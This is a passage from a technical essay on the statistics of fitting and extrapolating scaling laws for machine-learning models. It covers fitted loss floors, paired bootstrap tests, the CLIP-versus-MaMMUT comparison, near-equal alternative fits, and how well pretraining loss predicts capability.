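Researchers also have to decide whether the models share a floor, and this choice can change the result. U and M have exponents of 0.5 and 0.3 when each has its own floor. With any common floor, a straight-line fit to the three logarithms of the reducible loss gives them the same exponent, because their losses match at both ends of the range.

Lourie and colleagues ran into the problem when they compared two designs of language model, pre-norm and post-norm. Pre-norm places the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network at a stable scale, before each block's main computation, and post-norm places them after it. The group tuned both designs with at least 128 random configurations at each of three model sizes, fitted the laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. When each design had its own floor, the fitted laws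 predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm beyond the sizes tested, but with a shared floor they predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. Both versions predicted performance at the largest size about equally well, so the check did not show which was right.

The group chose pre-norm because it performed better near the range of the data and was easier to tune. They warn that comparing extrapolated laws amounts to comparing estimates of the floor, which varied widely when they fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs.

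For two language models that predict the same text, it is reasonable to assume a common floor if both designs could approach the best possible prediction. This assumption is less reasonable when one model has an input the other lacks. In that case, theory implies only that the floor with both inputs can't be higher than the floor with one, provided both models are large enough to use their inputs. Imposing this inequality should stabilise the fit while still allowing the second input to lower the floor.

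### How small a gap the runs can show

Before training anything, researchers can calculate the smallest gap between exponents that their design could detect. The table assumes one run per model at each of five training sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. It also assumes a random error of about 3 percent in each run's reducible loss and true exponents near 0.3. Each entry is the gap at which a 95 percent interval for the difference would just exclude zero.

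| Range of training sizes | Floors known | Floors fitted separately |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 100-fold | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.015 | 0.05 |

Over a tenfold range with fitted floors, the test has no practical value because the detectable gap is more than twice the difference between the exponents Khandelwal and colleagues reported for text (0.34) and vision (0.51). Fitting the floor widens the detectable gap so much because, over a short range, changing the floor bends the curve in almost the same way as changing the exponent. Four independent repeats of every run would halve all the entries, but extending the range from tenfold to a hundredfold would cut those in the last column by almost three quarters.

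### A paired bootstrap

When researchers repeat the whole experiment with reshuffled data, they can bootstrap the difference in exponents directly. They draw shuffles at random with replacement, refit both models' curves to the losses from those shuffles, and record β_M − β_U. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the recorded values as the interval for the difference. Drawing whole shuffles keeps the points of a nested curve together, so the interval reflects their shared errors.

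Pairing matters because an easy training subset or test set usually helps both models, so the errors in their exponents tend to be correlated. If each exponent has a standard error of 0.02 and the correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.013. Treating the models as independent gives 0.028.

Two exponents can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap, so checking for overlap is a mistake. For example, exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, each with an interval of plus or minus 0.04, have overlapping intervals. But even without pairing, the interval for their difference of 0.06 excludes zero, running from about 0.005 to 0.115.

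The same bootstrap should also include the difference between the two models' predicted losses at the data size of interest. Someone buying data needs this difference, and it is often more stable than the exponents because errors in the floor, prefactor and exponent partly cancel near the measured range.

Using the same formula for both models may also bias the comparison. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) collected about 1,000 training runs each for CLIP models and language models, and used them to build a program that predicts the result of any new run. The paper then fitted scaling laws to small runs and used them to predict the loss at 20 times the compute. When the small runs were chosen by a search algorithm that concentrates on promising settings, Hoffmann's formula was much more accurate than a simpler power law for CLIP, but the simpler law was more accurate for language models. A comparison that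 used only one of these formulas could therefore favour one kind of model because the formula suits it better. To guard against this, researchers can hold out the largest run of each model and test how well every candidate formula predicts it.

Whatever the test finds, a report should show both fitted curves with their intervals, and the interval for the difference between the exponents. Readers can then see whether the curves separate within the measured range or only beyond it.

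### Proteins and genes as inputs for predicting drug response

Branson and colleagues trained models to predict how strongly a drug acts on a line of cancer cells. Each model's input was either gene activity, the amounts of different proteins, or phosphoproteomics, which records the phosphate tags that help to switch proteins on and off. Gene and protein data were available for 877 cell lines, but only 38 lines had all three kinds of measurement.

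They repeated the whole procedure for 30 random splits of the cell lines, never putting the same line in both the training and test sets. The table shows the mean squared error of neural networks and of a simple rule that predicts each drug's average effect regardless of the cells.

| Input | 38 cell lines | 877 cell lines |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphoproteomics | 1.84 | not available |
| Gene activity | 1.86 | 1.61 |
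| Proteins | 1.88 | 1.64 |
| Average effect of the drug | 2.10 | 1.88 |

The phosphoproteomic curve had a shape similar to the other two over the 38 cell lines. The team did not fit an exponent, but inferred that with about as many cell lines as the other inputs, phosphoproteomic data would do as well as gene activity or slightly better, which would cut its error by about 15 percent. The forecast assumes that the phosphoproteomic curve, measured on up to about 7,000 drug and cell-line pairs, will follow another curve out to about 199,000 pairs, a 29-fold extension.

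Most of the forecast improvement may be unrelated to phosphoproteomics. Between the small and large sets, the error of the simple rule, which uses no measurements of the cells, fell by 10 percent, and the error with gene activity fell by 13 percent. Some of both reductions may come from the different test lines.

The ranking at 38 lines is also unreliable. The neural networks did best with phosphoproteomics, by 0.02 with standard errors of 0.05, but gradient-boosted trees did worst with it, at 2.00 against 1.93 for genes and 1.90 for proteins. The trees did slightly better with proteins than with genes at 38 lines but slightly worse at 877, so the small set would have given the wrong ranking for the only pair the team could check.

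In the larger set, the curves for the simple rule and both cell measurements stayed close together up to about 500 drug and cell line pairs, and then the simple rule levelled off. Branson and colleagues warn that the phosphoproteomic curve could likewise diverge from the others, in either direction. They also judged that the curves on the larger set had already reached diminishing returns, where no reliable forecast is possible.

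Their data also show why pairing the errors by split helps. With the trees and 877 lines, gene activity gave an error of 1.54 and proteins 1.56, and each error varied by 0.07 from split to split. Gene activity had the lower error in 25 of the 30 splits, so its small advantage is more consistent than it appears from the separate averages.

### CLIP against MaMMUT

Nezhurina and colleagues compared CLIP with MaMMUT, which learns to match images with captions, as CLIP does, and also to write the captions. Both train on the same image-caption pairs, so the comparison is between training objectives, not modalities. It is still one of the more careful comparisons of fitted curves in multimodal learning. The researchers trained models of 15 configurations on 1.28 million to 3.07 billion pairs, tuned the batch size, learning rate and warm-up for each run, and fitted ImageNet error against training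 compute.

CLIP did better with little compute, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10^19 and 10^20 operations on all three training data sets. Their fitted exponents on ImageNet were almost identical, at 0.227 for CLIP and 0.233 for MaMMUT. The fitted error floor was 0.111 for CLIP and 0.076 for MaMMUT, so MaMMUT's predicted lead at large scale comes mainly from its lower floor. Exponents alone can't show which model scales better, so the paper compares the slopes of the fitted curves at chosen amounts of compute.

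At 2.1 × 10^21 operations, more than any run in the fit used, the group predicted an ImageNet accuracy of 79.6 percent for CLIP (95 percent interval 78.8 to 80.4) and 81.6 percent for MaMMUT (81.1 to 82.1). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference looks decisive. The group also published enough measurements to check such predictions. The first two rows of the table are for the largest models trained on 3.07 billion pairs, which the group had left out of the fit. The last two are for smaller models trained on 12.8 billion pairs.

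| | CLIP | MaMMUT | MaMMUT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.07 billion pairs, predicted | 77.3% | 79.7% | 2.4 points |
| 3.07 billion pairs, measured | 78.4% | 79.4% | 1.0 point |
| 12.8 billion pairs, predicted | 79.6% | 82.0% | 2.4 points |
| 12.8 billion pairs, measured | 79.2% | 80.3% | 1.1 points |

MaMMUT won both times, but by less than half the predicted margin, and it used over 20 percent more compute than CLIP for the same number of pairs. The group attributes the shortfall at 12.8 billion pairs to repetition, since the data set has only 1.4 billion different pairs and the models saw each about nine times. That can't be the whole explanation, because the predicted margin was just as overstated at 3.07 billion pairs, where the models saw each pair only about twice.

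The intervals were also too narrow. In its first check, the group fitted the laws to runs below 2.5 × 10^20 operations and predicted the accuracy of six larger runs. Only two of the six measured accuracies fell inside their 95 percent intervals, one of them exactly on the edge. The intervals account for uncertainty in the fitted constants but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong, which matters more as the predictions move away from the data.

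Dropping the floor from the formula raised the typical error on the six held-out runs from 1.3 to 1.6 points for CLIP and from 0.8 to 2.0 points for MaMMUT. The choice of horizontal axis also mattered. When the group fitted error against the number of pairs and then chose the best number of pairs for the same 2.1 × 10^21 operations, the predicted accuracies were 79.4 percent for CLIP and 79.8 percent for MaMMUT, with overlapping intervals. By that fit, MaMMUT's main advantage is that it needs about half as many pairs.

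The exponents and floors also changed from one fit to the next, even when MaMMUT led throughout the larger runs.

| Error measured | CLIP exponent | CLIP floor | MaMMUT exponent | MaMMUT floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, learning rate decays during training | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet, constant learning rate | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Segmentation (labelling every pixel), after further training | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

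In the last two rows, MaMMUT has a much larger exponent than CLIP and also a higher floor. With the fitted segmentation constants, MaMMUT overtakes CLIP at about 10^18 operations, but CLIP leads again beyond about 6 × 10^21, roughly ten times the compute of the largest run in that fit. The group concludes from the same curves that MaMMUT scales better, which is true within the measured range. The second crossing depends on a difference of 0.03 between the two fitted floors, which is too small to rely on, because changing only the learning-rate schedule moved MaMMUT's floor by 0.12 in the ImageNet fits.

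## Extrapolating beyond the largest run

The second crossing between CLIP and MaMMUT lies at about ten times the compute of the largest run in its fit, so it is a forecast, like most conclusions drawn from data exponents. Such forecasts go wrong for three reasons. Runs scatter by chance, so repeating the experiment would give a slightly different curve. Quite different curves can fit the same runs almost equally well. The curve itself may also change at a size that nobody has reached yet. More runs reduce the error from scatter, and a thorough search of possible curves finds the other good fits, but neither can detect a change beyond the data.

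### How sampling error grows with distance

If researchers know the reducible loss at their largest run exactly but underestimate β by 0.02, the standard error in the refit of Hoffmann's language-model runs, their forecast of the reducible loss at k times the data will be too high by a factor of k^0.02. The error is about 5 percent at 10 times the data and 15 percent at 1,000 times, growing by about 5 percent with each tenfold increase.

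Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, draw this as a band that widens steadily around the forecast on logarithmic axes. They note that the band holds only if the floor is known and the power law continues. Researchers rarely know the floor, and fitting it changes the result a great deal. The table assumes five runs evenly spaced over a 100-fold range of data, a true exponent of 0.3 and a random error of 3 percent in each run's reducible loss. Each entry is the approximate standard error of the forecast, as a percentage of the reducible loss at that size.

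| Size of the forecast run | Floor known | Floor fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the largest run | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 10 times larger | 4.0% | 18% |
| 100 times larger | 5.8% | 59% |
| 1,000 times larger | 7.7% | 150% |

With a fitted floor, the extrapolation error grows much faster than the logarithm of the distance. An error in the floor is a fixed amount of loss, so it becomes a larger fraction of the reducible loss as the reducible loss shrinks. Here the floor's standard error is 6 percent of the smallest run's reducible loss, which is twice the reducible loss remaining at 1,000 times the largest run (3 percent).

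Lourie and colleagues saw this happen with real models. They fitted curves to separate samples of 128 runs, at 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but spread apart farther from it, because the estimated floors varied widely. The researchers conclude that nobody can estimate a floor reliably until the curve has begun to flatten. This is one reason a computed crossing point can move so far when the runs are repeated.

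The forecast is most sensitive to errors in the largest and smallest runs. In the design above, with a known floor and a forecast at 1,000 times the largest run, a 1 percent error in the largest run moves the forecast by 1.8 percent in the same direction. A 1 percent error in the smallest run moves it by 1.4 percent in the opposite direction, and one in the middle run moves it by only 0.2 percent. So if poor tuning leaves the smallest model's loss too high, the forecast for a large model will be too low.

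Lourie and colleagues use this to plan experiments. Given a compute budget, they calculate how many hyperparameter configurations to try at each size to minimize the expected error at the target size. The plan allows larger errors near the middle of the range. It assigns many runs to the smallest models, which use very little compute, and few to the largest, which use much more per run. They have not yet carried it out.

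### Different curves that fit equally well

Even if the runs had no reducible noise, the data might not determine a single curve, because a higher floor can offset a steeper exponent. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 term for many different models explaining the same data about equally well.

Their clearest case uses synthetic data. They generated ten losses for training compute between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, added 2 percent random noise, and fitted L = E + A/C^α, where C is compute. They ran the standard search from two different starting points. The scores of the two resulting fits differed by less than 0.12 percent, and both were within 1 percent of the best possible. At 300 times the largest run, the two fits differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. A researcher who ran the search only once would have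 reported one of these fits with no reason to suspect that the other existed.

They then examined four published sets of language-model runs: 123 from Hoffmann's group, 133 from Meta's Llama 3, 149 from a study at Apple, and 81 from Delphi, an openly published series of models. For each set, they fitted the usual five-constant law by the standard method and recorded its score. They searched for other constants that scored as well or better, and kept those that gave the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the largest run. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed by 14-fold to 146-fold between these fits.

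Those ranges are wide partly because the standard method did not reach the best possible score on any of the four sets, and a worse score lets more alternative fits qualify. When Mlodozeniec and Frei used a finer grid of starting points, the ranges generally narrowed. However, they found the extreme fits by local search, which can miss some, so the true range at each score is at least as wide as the one they report.

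A 14-fold gap in compute corresponds to a smaller gap in loss. If total loss falls with a compute exponent of 0.05, as in most studies of language models, 14 times the compute lowers the loss by about 12 percent and 146 times lowers it by about 22 percent. This uncertainty therefore matters less for predicting the final loss than for deciding how much compute to buy.

### A search that returns a range

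Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound to find the whole range of curves that fit almost equally well. This is the same box-by-box search that showed how far the standard method had stopped from the best score. A box might contain every curve with a floor between 0.05 and 0.08, a reducible loss at the smallest size between 0.28 and 0.32, and an exponent between 0.5 and 0.6.

Researchers first measure every size relative to the smallest run, which lets them replace the prefactor with the reducible loss at that run, and the exponent β with e^(−β). The predicted loss at every measured size then rises whenever either of these constants or the irreducible loss rises. The lowest prediction in a box is therefore at the corner where all three constants are smallest, and the highest is at the corner where all three are largest.

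In the three-point curve-fitting example, the measured loss at 100,000 examples is 0.130. The highest loss that any curve in the box above predicts at that size is 0.08 + 0.32/√100 = 0.112, so every curve in the box is at least 14 percent too low there. If the program has already found a fit that scores better than any curve with an error that large could, it can discard the whole box without trying any curve inside it. Otherwise it cuts the box in half along its widest side and checks each half. It stops when the best fit found so far is provably within a chosen tolerance of the best possible.

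A variant of the search finds the range of forecasts. The program ranks the boxes by the highest loss they allow at the target size and discards those that cannot contain a near-optimal fit. It keeps splitting the top-ranked box until every curve inside it is near-optimal, then takes that box's highest prediction as the upper end of the range. The same search, ranking boxes by the lowest loss they allow, finds the lower end. Every fit within the tolerance has a forecast inside the range, provided its constants lie within the limits the researchers set at the start.

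This is quick for a law with three constants, and each end of the range took at most 45 seconds in the synthetic example. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of constants. Finding ranges at a tight tolerance for the five-constant laws needed more computing than the group had available, so it used local search on the published runs.

The range of forecasts from near-equal fits leaves out sampling error. In the synthetic example, it covered only fits that scored within 1 percent of the best. With ten points, three constants, squared errors and normal noise, the usual 95 percent interval for a forecast would include fits whose sum of squared errors is up to 80 percent above the minimum. The 1 percent range is therefore a lower limit on the uncertainty.

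It also leaves out every curve that the formula cannot describe. The synthetic losses came from a power law without a floor, whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10^18 operations. At 300 times the largest run, the true loss is 0.045, far below the certified range of forecasts, which runs from 0.120 to 0.239. The formula has a floor and a single exponent, so it can fit the change in slope only by raising the floor.

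### Breaks that the data cannot show

A change in slope beyond the measured range leaves almost no trace in the data, unlike a change within the range, which produces a pattern in the fit's errors. Suppose the reducible loss follows the broken power law described earlier, with a fairly sharp bend (f = 0.5) and an exponent of 0.3 well below some data size and either 0.5 or 0.1 well above it. The table shows the true reducible loss divided by the value predicted by extending the early curve.

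| Data, relative to the break | Exponent rises to 0.5 | Exponent falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.999 | 1.001 |
| Same size | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 10 times | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 100 times | 0.40 | 2.51 |

If the largest run uses a tenth of the data at which the curve bends, the bend changes that run's reducible loss by only 0.1 percent. Even careful experiments can't detect a change that small, because changing the random seed alone can move the loss by more. Yet at 100 times the data where the bend occurs, the extrapolated power law's forecast is too high or too low by a factor of 2.5.

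Jain and colleagues summarise the work that introduced such formulas. Caballero and colleagues proposed the broken power law to cover random guessing, ordinary decline, saturation and double descent (a loss that rises before it falls again) in a single formula. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also modelled learning curves in several regions. Both groups worked with image models trained on millions of examples, and mainly tested how well their formulas fitted. Fitting a break that the data contain is much easier than forecasting one, because the constant that sets the break's position has no visible effect on runs far below it.

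Jain's group encountered the problem on small data sets. In one example, a plain power law fitted to subsets with only a few images per class overestimated the data the model needed by a factor of 12. The group's piecewise law reduced the factor to 1.9. Overestimates are expensive because a team can buy more data later but cannot recover money already spent on labelling images it didn't need.

To limit overestimates, the group collected data in rounds instead of all at once. In each round, they add either the estimated amount or the amount at which three standard deviations of the forecast reach a fixed limit, whichever is smaller. They then retrain the model, add the new point to the fit and repeat. In the same example, this took two rounds and ended with 1.2 times the necessary data. Across all their data sets, the piecewise law and the limit together cut the overestimate by 76 percent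 for classification and 91 percent for object detection.

Saturation can also arrive with little warning. Zhao and Ren analyse a model in which a learner must see each feature of the data once to learn it. The k-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to 1/k^ζ, and not knowing it adds loss proportional to 1/k^b, so the data-scaling exponent is (b − 1)/ζ. The earlier model of rare cases is this model with b = ζ.

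That result assumes an endless list of features. If the list is finite, the features eventually run out and the remaining error falls faster than any power law. Suppose there are a million features and b = ζ = 1.5, which gives an exponent of 0.33. With a thousandth of the data needed to cover every feature, the error is only 10 percent below the endless-list curve. With a tenth of the data needed, it is 46 percent below, and soon afterwards almost no error remains.

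In a forecast of total loss, a fit to the early part of the curve would account for the missing tail by setting the floor too low. The extended curve would then keep falling below the true floor after the real model had stopped improving. A small model can stop much sooner because it runs out of capacity. Zhao and Ren plot the loss of Pythia, a public series of language models, on a word-prediction test. The small models level off as training continues, while the 12-billion-parameter model keeps improving.

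Extrapolation can also underestimate progress when the loss drops late. A task that depends on two inputs at once can stay at the guessing level until the model has seen enough pairs, so a fit to runs below that threshold predicts no progress. The choice of error measure can create a similar delay. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one Delphi model, reports that accuracy on its benchmarks stays near chance below about 10^21 operations, even where the probabilities the model gives to right answers improve smoothly. Marin therefore fits its law to the probabilities and then converts them to accuracy using a separate collection of models. This removes the delay when the scoring causes it, but it would not help with the digit-sum task, where the loss itself stays flat.

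### Larger runs that came out as predicted

Despite these problems, several forecasts held up when researchers trained the larger model. The Delphi forecast extrapolated the furthest. The Marin team registered it in advance, based on models trained with at most about 1/300 of the compute of the largest run. That run, with 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10^23 operations, finished within 0.2 percent of the predicted loss.

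If total loss falls with a compute exponent of 0.05, a miss of 0.2 percent in loss corresponds to about 4 percent in compute, which is very accurate for a 300-fold extrapolation in compute. But compute is the product of model size and data. If both grew in proportion, 300 times the compute is only about 17 times the data, so the run tests a data exponent over a much shorter range than a compute exponent.

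Delphi is also one of the four sets on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits at least 14-fold apart at 300 times the compute. This is compatible with the successful forecast, because they searched for the most extreme curves, and an ordinary fit usually lies somewhere between them. The Marin team also used a single training recipe, with a rule for lowering the learning rate in longer runs, so its larger models were more likely to stay on the same curve. We can't tell from one success how often forecasts made this way would be as accurate.

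The best evidence for multimodal models comes from Khandelwal and colleagues, who held three runs out of their fit and predicted the text, vision and audio loss of each. Eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6 percent of the measured loss, and six were within 1.1 percent.

They trained the first of these models from scratch, with 12.6 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, of which 185 billion were text. The other two runs continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter model already trained on 100 billion text tokens. One run added 50 billion tokens that were mostly images and sound, with each of those data sets repeated once, and the other added 50 billion mostly text tokens. The last column of the table uses the fitted floors of 1.91 for text, 5.67 for vision and 4.365 for audio.

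| Run | Modality | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error, total loss | Error, reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Text | 2.426 | 2.487 | +2.5% | +11.8% |
| From scratch | Vision | 6.424 | 6.419 | −0.1% | −0.7% |
| From scratch | Audio | 5.259 | 5.147 | −2.1% | −12.5% |
| Continued, mostly images and sound | Text | 2.784 | 2.597 | −6.7% | −21.4% |
| Continued, mostly images and sound | Vision | 6.218 | 6.225 | +0.1% | +1.2% |
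| Continued, mostly images and sound | Audio | 5.023 | 5.018 | −0.1% | −0.8% |
| Continued, mostly text | Text | 2.590 | 2.563 | −1.0% | −4.0% |
| Continued, mostly text | Vision | 6.487 | 6.597 | +1.7% | +13.5% |
| Continued, mostly text | Audio | 5.307 | 5.302 | −0.1% | −0.6% |

The one large prediction error came from a change in the loss curve. When images and sound were added to the training mixture, the already trained model's text loss rose sharply, and the 10 billion text tokens in the new mixture were too few for it to settle. Khandelwal and colleagues expect that longer training would bring the loss back to the predicted value, but they have not tested this.

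### Why 2.5 percent can be 12 percent

The last two columns differ because the fitted floor E makes up most of each loss L. Every forecast includes this floor whatever the exponent is, so measuring the error relative to L makes the exponent look more accurate than it is. The error relative to L − E is larger by a factor of L/(L − E). For the run from scratch, this factor is 2.426/0.516, or 4.7, for the text loss and 8.5 for the vision loss.

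The difference matters to anyone who plans to buy data. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5, a floor of 2.0 and a β of 0.34, and a forecast misses the loss by 2 percent. That is 0.05 out of 0.5, or 10 percent of the reducible loss, and correcting it takes about 32 percent more data. At a β of 0.1, it takes 2.6 times the original amount of data. The percentages in the table depend on fitted floors, which are uncertain, and a higher floor would make the same misses a larger share of the reducible loss.

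Khandelwal and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.999 between the nine predicted and measured losses. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the three modalities have very different losses, around 2.6 for text, 5.2 for audio and 6.4 for vision. Predicting each modality's average every time, with no scaling law, would give a correlation of 0.997.

The distances were short too. The largest models in the fit had 8.3 billion parameters and were trained on 150 billion tokens, so the run from scratch was about 1.5 times larger in parameters and 1.3 times in tokens. The text term depends only on text tokens, which increased from 100 to 185 billion. Over that distance, an error of 0.1 in the text exponent would change the data term by only about 6 percent, so even a seriously wrong β would hardly affect the prediction. The run's 7.5 billion vision and 7.5 billion audio tokens were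 well inside the fitted range, so the predictions for those modalities did not test data extrapolation. The continued runs used a model size from the fit and tested a new way of training.

In a longer test among its own runs, the group fitted the law to only the smaller models and used it to predict the losses of the 8.3-billion-parameter model.

| Largest model in the fit (billions of parameters) | Distance to the predicted model | Worst error in total loss |
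|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 times | 8.3% |
| 1.4 | 5.9 times | 6.9% |
| 2.9 | 2.9 times | 4.1% |
| 4.9 | 1.7 times | 2.5% |

The worst error grows roughly with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance, by about 9 percent of the total loss for each factor of ten in model size. The fits over short ranges also had more runs missing, so distance is not the only cause. The 8.3 percent error was on audio, where only about a sixth of the loss is reducible, so it is around half of the reducible loss. In that fit, the audio model-size exponent, α, was 4.25, compared with 0.32 when all six sizes were included. These results test extrapolation only in model size, because the data in the predicted runs stayed within the range of the fit. Nobody has yet tested the law's data exponents for images or audio far beyond the range of the data.

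### A protocol for forecasts

Researchers should hold out their largest training sizes before fitting, so that the ratio between the largest held-out size and the largest fitted size is at least as large as the ratio they intend to extrapolate across. Suppose a team has seven training sizes, doubling from 1 to 64 billion tokens, and wants to predict the loss at 256 billion, which is 4 times its largest run. It can fit the five sizes up to 16 billion and test its predictions at 32 and 64 billion, which are 2 and 4 times the largest fitted size. The team's runs span only a factor of 64, so they cannot test a forecast at 100 times the largest run, and the team should state this alongside any such forecast.

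Testing extrapolation at two distances is better than testing at one, because the formula that predicts best at the shorter distance may do worse at the longer one. When Khandelwal's group predicted the largest model from a fit to models of up to 4.9 billion parameters, a version of the law without transfer between modalities had a slightly lower worst error than the full law (2.2 percent against 2.5). When the fit stopped at 0.9 billion parameters, the full law had the lower worst error (8.3 percent against 10.6).

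The team should write down its predictions before it looks at the held-out losses, then report each prediction error as a share of the reducible loss, separately for each modality. It should then refit each formula that passes this test, using all seven sizes. For each formula, it should find the highest and lowest forecasts among fits that score nearly as well as the best one, within a tolerance based on the noise in the runs. Branch and bound is guaranteed to find this range for formulas with three constants. For formulas with five, the team can search from many starting points, though the true range may be wider than the one it finds.

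The published forecast should be the range across all these fits and formulas, widened by the spread from repeated runs. In the three-point example, the three formulas that fit perfectly give a range of 0.088 to 0.130 at a million examples, before widening.

A report should give the extrapolation distance alongside the forecast range, as a multiple of the largest run's token count in the relevant modality, and list model size and compute separately. It should also say whether the larger run would use new or repeated data, and whether the data mixture and training method would stay the same, since the forecast has no support if they change. If the range is too wide for the decision, the team can train an intermediate-sized run, as Jain's group did, and refit before committing to the full one.

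## Using a fitted exponent in a forecast of AI progress

A fitted learning curve predicts the loss of one kind of model, trained by one recipe, on any amount of data D. A forecaster of AI progress also has to estimate whether that much data will exist, what a model with that loss can do, and how the training recipe will change, as it probably will before the model is trained. An error in any of these estimates can matter more than an error in β.

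### How much data a forecast can assume

Both the computing budget and the supply of data limit D. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so developers have to divide a larger budget between a bigger model and more data. With the text exponents that Khandelwal and colleagues fitted, both 0.34, the best split increases N and D by the same factor. Ten times the compute then allows about 3.2 times the text, and the reducible loss falls by 32 percent. A forecaster who enters ten times the text and forgets the model-size term would predict a fall of 54 percent.

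Data supply becomes the limit when the budget allows for more data than exist. Khandelwal and colleagues note that public image collections are typically much larger than public audio ones. Their examples are MINT-1T, which has a trillion tokens of combined text and images, and Unsupervised People's Speech, which has a million hours of recordings, or 144 billion tokens at 40 per second. The speech collection is about six times the size of the audio data in the group's largest audio-only run.

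Image supply is harder to state in tokens because the count depends on the tokenizer. Nezhurina's group reused 1.4 billion different image-caption pairs about nine times. Counted once each, those pairs contain 1.4 trillion image tokens at 1,024 per image, or 0.36 trillion at 256 per image. This choice changes D but not the exponent, so a forecaster has to count the supply with the same tokenizer as the fit.

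These collections set only a lower limit on the supply, because developers also have private data, as OpenAI did for CLIP, and the counts above leave out video. A forecaster who expects video to relieve a shortage needs an exponent for it, but Khandelwal and colleagues left long-form video to future work.

If an ability depends on two inputs together, the relevant supply is the number of paired examples, because unpaired examples did nothing for synergy in Ma and Narayanan's experiments. Developers can make pairs synthetically, as with some of the audio-text sequences in Khandelwal's training data. But an automatic transcript mostly repeats information already in the recording, so such pairs probably can't teach a model much that only the combination of inputs would reveal.

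### What repeated data is worth

Developers who run out of fresh images or sound can train on the same data again. The table uses the repetition formula that Khandelwal's group published in October 2026. Each entry is the amount of fresh data equivalent to the repeated data, in multiples of the original data set.

| Passes over the same data | Vision | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 2.20 |
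| 5 | 1.98 | 2.58 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.76 |

Five passes over a vision data set take five times the compute of one pass. If each pass helped as much as new data, an exponent of 0.51 would cut the data term by 56 percent. According to the table, five passes cut it by 29 percent, and endless repetition would cut it by only 30 percent. This is consistent with the group's measurements, in which five passes over 5 billion tokens did no better at any model size than one pass over about 15 billion different tokens.

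Text seems to tolerate repetition better than images do, since earlier work found that up to four passes did little harm. The difference may arise partly because Khandelwal et al. used sparse models. They cite evidence that sparse models overfit to repeated text sooner than dense ones, so a dense model might gain more from repeated images.

The group's example plan for training on 15 trillion tokens still relies on repeated data. The extra passes over images and sound take up about 3.75 trillion tokens of training but are equivalent to only about 1.6 trillion fresh ones. The plan leaves 5.3 trillion tokens of fresh text unused because it weights all three modalities equally, and adding text would improve their average less than repeating images and sound does. Under those assumptions, images and sound run short before text does.

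### What a model with a given loss can do

The best evidence that loss predicts ability is a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which Lourie and colleagues call the perplexity-capability correspondence. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. Language models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss had the same capabilities, even when they differed in size, hyperparameters, design or tokenizer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led some of the early work on scaling laws.

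The condition about data matters for multimodal forecasts because adding images to the training set changes the data, so the finding no longer applies. A text-only model and a multimodal model could have the same text loss but quite different abilities.

We also can't tell from the correspondence which abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has yet reached. Lourie and colleagues cite another 2025 study, also led by Lourie, which found that as few as 39 percent of downstream tasks (tests of ability, as opposed to pretraining loss) scale reliably. On other tasks, performance may stay flat and then jump, or get worse as models grow. Choosing a better metric smooths out some of these irregularities, but not all.

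OpenAI's published losses illustrate how a fitted exponent can forecast loss without forecasting capabilities. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If total loss falls with a compute exponent of 0.05, as in most studies of language models, going from 0.91 to 0.76 on an unchanged curve takes about 37 times the compute. A forecaster could have done that calculation in 2023, but it would not have shown that the mathematical results would appear at 0.76. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, says in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity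 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The table gives figures from Kaplan's article as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
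|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of these models, but o3 scores 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase also concludes that models can improve with little change in loss, citing OpenAI's data, where the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining.

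### Why losses on different modalities do not add up

A forecaster can't combine a multimodal model's losses for text, images and sound into one measure of ability, because the losses are in different units. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a picture into 256 tokens, which a model predicts with a loss of 8 each, and another cuts it into 1,024 tokens with a loss of 2 each. The loss on the whole picture is 2,048 either way, but the loss per token is four times higher with the first tokenizer. A sum of per-token losses would therefore give images more weight with the first tokenizer, just because it cuts them into fewer tokens.

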